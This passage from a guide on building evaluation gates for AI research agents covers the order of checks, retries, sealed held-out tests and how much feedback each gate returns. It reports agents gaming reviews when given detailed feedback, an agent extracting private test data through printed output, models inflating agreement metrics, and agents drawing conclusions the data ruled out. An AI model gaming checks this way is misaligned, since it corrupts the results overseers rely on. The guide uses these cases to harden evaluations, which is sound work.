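The rule is to run checks in order of cost divided by the fraction of candidates rejected, lowest first. A $1 check that rejects 2 percent of candidates has a ratio of 50, and a $20 check that rejects 75 percent has a ratio of about 27, so the $20 check goes first. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) reports that several researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s. The rule assumes that test results are independent. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known method solves large cases quickly.

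The rule is also based only on cost. A sealed test works only once, so it may belong near the end even if it costs almost nothing to run.

*Systematic Exploration of 4-Expert Heterogeneous Mixture-of-Experts via Automated Pipeline Search* (2026) describes a program that assembles neural networks automatically and screens them with quick checks before they reach a GPU. A syntax check takes less than a millisecond, and a trial run on a CPU takes at most half a second. A comparison with earlier programs then removes duplicates. Early checks like these need to reproduce the conditions that make candidates fail in the full evaluation. At first the trial run used images of 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than those in the full evaluation, and three of the first five networks passed it but failed later.

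Some errors pass all the quick checks. A physics answer that violates a conservation law can be rejected immediately, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a stretch of DNA may pass several quick tests for a protein-coding sequence and fail only under a longer scan.

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a system that scores each design in two to five minutes and stops when one reaches 85 points with no part below 60. Only that design goes to an outside certification body. The paper concludes that its internal threshold faithfully predicts certification, but one certified design can't establish that. Even if only one in ten designs above the threshold deserved certification, the first one submitted could be that one by chance.

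### When a gate costs more than it saves

The three gates in the example reject 27 percent of the real blockers, or about 14 of the 50. Nobody is likely to notice, because nobody follows up rejected molecules. Seven such gates would reject more than half of the real blockers. Retesting a sample of the rejects is an inefficient way to measure the loss, since only 5 of the 765 molecules the screen rejects are real blockers. Running 100 known blockers through all three gates would measure the loss to within about 9 percentage points.

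Because gates also reject real discoveries, using fewer makes sense when a real discovery is valuable and a false lead is cheap to abandon. Without the outside test, the project would keep four more real blockers and save about $30,000, but also accept 17 more false ones. If each false lead wastes $5,000 of later work, dropping the test pays once a real blocker is worth more than about $14,000. If the next step is a clinical trial, a false lead costs far more, and the project should keep the test.

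A gate is easy to misjudge if you look only at its neighbours. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) analyses systems that pass questions from cheap language models to more expensive ones. In one example, a model that handles only a tenth of the questions cuts the average cost from 22 to 12.8, because without it a later checker would have sent those questions to the most expensive model. The paper recommends comparing the whole path with and without the stage.

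For the assay with shared errors, that comparison is close. The assay saves about $40,000 in outside tests, or about $36,000 after its own cost, and reduces the final number of false molecules from 19 to 11, but it loses four real blockers. An assay with unrelated errors would also lose four, but it would save $83,000 after its own cost and leave only two false molecules.

### Drop, revise, repeat or advance

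A gate needs more outcomes than pass and fail:

- Drop the candidate if a valid test shows that the idea doesn't work.
- Revise it if the failure has a specific cause that someone can fix. The revised version is a new candidate and starts again at the first gate.
- Repeat the test if it gave no valid verdict, or if noise could have decided the result.
- Advance the candidate if it passes.

The choice between "drop" and "repeat" needs a written rule, because a disappointing result creates a strong incentive to find fault with the test. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, allows reruns for unreadable or empty answers, tool failures and timeouts, but not for valid answers that are wrong.

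Repetition is also necessary because small gates are very noisy. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) reports on a gate that ran 20 tasks once with the current agent and once with the proposed one. In a control condition where the two agents were identical, the success rate still fell from 55 to 30 percent in one comparison and from 60 to 45 percent in another, so the gate could easily have rejected a real improvement.

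*ScienceClaw* (2026) requires improvement in at least two test episodes and allows at most one to get worse. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed task as fixed only if it passes twice. If an unfixed task passes by luck 30 percent of the time, requiring two passes cuts the chance of a false fix to 9 percent, but a real fix that works 80 percent of the time will then pass only 64 percent of the time. Passes should be retested as well as failures, because retesting only failures can nearly double the share of false candidates that get through.

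Different gates should check different things. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent built benchmarks that were meant to be hard for other agents. A rule based only on low scores would have rewarded the agent for impossible tasks too, so its own reference solution had to score at least 0.9 before any other agent tried the benchmark, with up to ten submissions per round. LLM judges then decided whether the tasks were valid and useful enough to build on. A cheap outside model attempted the benchmark from every round, and an expensive one attempted only the final choice. The agent never saw either model's results.

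On one benchmark built with detailed human guidance, the two models inside the loop scored 44 and 51 out of 100, and the cheap outside model scored 39. The benchmark was therefore also hard for a model that the agent had not optimized against. The quality judgements are less independent, because Muse Spark 1.1 both built the benchmarks and judged them.

The agent shouldn't apply the verdict itself. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents abandon an analysis when the data don't support it. Experts examined 32 cases in which an agent had carried on anyway. In 17, the final report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the data had ruled out.

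### A working case: gates for reading scientific texts

Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, ran an autoresearch loop with several kinds of gates. They studied papers on Bayesian models of the mind, which describe thinking as weighing evidence by the rules of probability. Language models judged whether a passage treats a Bayesian model as a description of what the brain does or only as a useful tool. The judging model picked one of seven bands on a scale from 0 to 100, then one of five positions within the band, either its midpoint or 4 or 8 points to either side.

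One expert labelled 251 passages, of which 151 served for tuning, 50 for development and 50 as a held-out test. A coding agent rewrote the instructions that three language models shared, in more than fifty attempts over twelve versions. The headline metric combined agreement on the scores with agreement on the bands, with 1 as perfect agreement. In its final form, the loop kept an edit only if it met four conditions on the tuning passages, compared with the best instructions so far:

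- The headline metric rose.
- The share of scores away from the midpoints fell by no more than two percentage points.
- Agreement on positions within a band fell by no more than 0.02, and never below −0.05.
- At most one more answer broke the format rules.

The paper's text lists the rise in the metric as one of four gates, while its flow chart shows four validity gates in addition to it. The best instructions in each version were then evaluated on the development set and the held-out test. Before the next version, the expert read the instructions and sample classifications and changed the gates if something was wrong.

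The expert found two faults. In the fifth version, which scored 0.81 on the held-out test, the models had put about 98 percent of their scores at the midpoint of a band. If one model gives a passage 56 and another gives it 72, they differ by 16 points. If both use the band's midpoint, 64, they agree perfectly, so the metric improved when the models stopped making fine distinctions.

The other fault was that the instructions named one band, Weak Realist, as the default and gave a rough expected frequency for each band. Models that follow such hints will agree more often regardless of a passage's content, and will also reproduce the distribution the researchers expected. Removing the hints lowered the metric by about 0.04.

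Both faults raised the headline metric, so a gate that required only a higher score would have let them through. The held-out test couldn't expose them either, because it used the same metric and instructions. A person had to look at what the models were doing. After that, a program could check for midpoint scores. The share of scores away from the midpoints rose from at most 3 percent in the early versions to 54 percent in the last. The final held-out score was 0.76, lower than before but more believable.

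The figure is still rough because only one expert labelled the passages, so nobody knows how well two experts would agree. The researchers also scored nearly every version on the same 50 test passages, though this is less worrying than usual because they twice accepted changes that lowered the score. A bigger concern is that the average hides weak agreement in the three middle bands. Across the 6,858 passages that the models finally classified, the combined agreement was 0.78, but on the 859 in those bands both measures were about 0.15.

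The study is better evidence for the expert audit than for the automatic gates. In the last version, the agent tried four edits and the loop kept one. The other three scored below it on the headline metric, so that metric alone was enough to reject them. The gate on the share of scores away from the midpoints allows a two-point drop from the previous best. Ten accepted edits could therefore lower that share by 20 points, which a fixed minimum would prevent.

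### After a failed gate

Telling an agent why it failed can help it correct the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that asking an agent to reflect adds no information, while the failed check and its error message can show which assumption was wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues found some support for this when they let agents test a draft on a training task before submitting it. An agent that could also rewrite its own tools produced a system that solved 41 percent of new software tasks with these trials and 32 percent without them. The trials made almost no difference for a simpler agent, and each figure comes from a single run.

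But if a gate reports its verdict to the agent, the agent can use that verdict to search for a way past the gate. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to get invalid results past a review. The agents succeeded within five rounds in 40.5 percent of cases when they received detailed feedback, and in 20.3 percent when they were told only that the results were rejected.

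In the molecule example, retries let more false results through even without such intent. Suppose the agent may alter a molecule that fails the outside test and resubmit it twice, and that the changes never turn a false molecule into a real one. If each retry has the same chance of passing as the first attempt, nearly all of the 40 real blockers pass, but so do five false ones instead of two, and the share of passing molecules that are real falls from 95 to 89 percent. If feedback raises a false molecule's chance to 30 percent on each retry, about 11 false ones pass and the share falls to 79 percent. A group may reasonably accept the first trade-off, since it recovers four real blockers, but it should decide before it knows which molecules failed.

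The plan therefore has to specify how much information each gate returns to the agent. Format checks and the search set can return full error messages with little harm, but later gates should return less. Wang and colleagues told their agent its accuracy on a validation set and which numbered tasks its last edit had fixed or broken, but never showed it the tasks. They acknowledge that even this feedback can inflate the validation score, so they measured the final result on other tasks.

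In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the system returned whatever a candidate program printed, so the agent could use it to obtain private test data. *AgentDiscover* fixed this by withholding printed output and error messages and making the private data inaccessible to candidate programs. On another task, the evaluator didn't check the length of the answer, and an output with only two data points scored 0.9259. The format check should catch this kind of error, since it can safely be reported to the agent.

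Once anyone changes the candidate, the instructions or the gates because of a held-out result, the next test needs a new held-out set. A run that crashes before producing a score doesn't use up the set. Where new data are too scarce for this, the US FDA offers a compromise in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities in medical scans. The FDA prefers new cases for every evaluation, but says companies that reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit each case to a small, fixed number of uses, log every access and give developers only summary results.

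The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for reused and never-used cases. A clearly better score on the reused cases suggests that the software has adapted to them. But the comparison is crude, because with 400 reused cases, 200 new ones and an accuracy of about 85 percent, chance alone could produce a six-point difference.

### A plan for one study

In this hypothetical study, an agent tries to improve a program that identifies birds from sound recordings. Volunteers have supplied 12,000 labelled recordings, each from a different garden. The researchers use 6,000 for training and 2,000 as the search set. A colleague with no stake in the result splits the other 4,000 equally into two tests, A and B, and seals them.

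| Gate | Condition for advancing | After a failure | What the agent learns | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Runs and names one species per recording | Revise | Full error message | 10 repairs per idea |
| Search set | Beats the current version in two training runs | Drop the idea | All scores and errors | 200 ideas |
| Audit by a programmer and a bird expert | Retraining gives the same score, and the code and 100 sample answers show no shortcut | Revise | One sentence on the fault | 2 returns |
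| Sealed test | Beats the original program with p below 0.025 | Return to the search once, then use test B | "Failed" | Tests A and B |
| New recordings by another group | The gain is at least one point | Report the failure | Nothing | 1 test |

The audit comes before the sealed test because a program that relies on a shortcut might pass the test, and would use it up even if it failed. If the new and original programs disagree on 200 of the 2,000 recordings in a sealed test, the new one must be right on at least 115 of those 200 to pass. A program that is truly two percentage points more accurate will pass about 79 percent of the time. The chance of passing a program that is no better stays below 5 percent across both tests.

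After a crash, the group can rerun the same test up to twice. If test A fails, the second search can use only the ideas left from the original 200. The project ends without a claim when the ideas run out, a third audit fails or test B fails. Statistical boundaries could also end data collection early within a test. If the bird expert finds that many labels are wrong, the group stops, corrects the labels in every set without showing the agent the sealed ones, and scores everything again.

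A program enforces the limits and records every verdict with the evidence behind it. Im needed such records to trace the customer-service gate's fault to shortened messages, because the overall success rates didn't show where it arose. If the new program passes a sealed test but fails on the other group's recordings, the group reports both results and limits its claim to recordings like the volunteers'.
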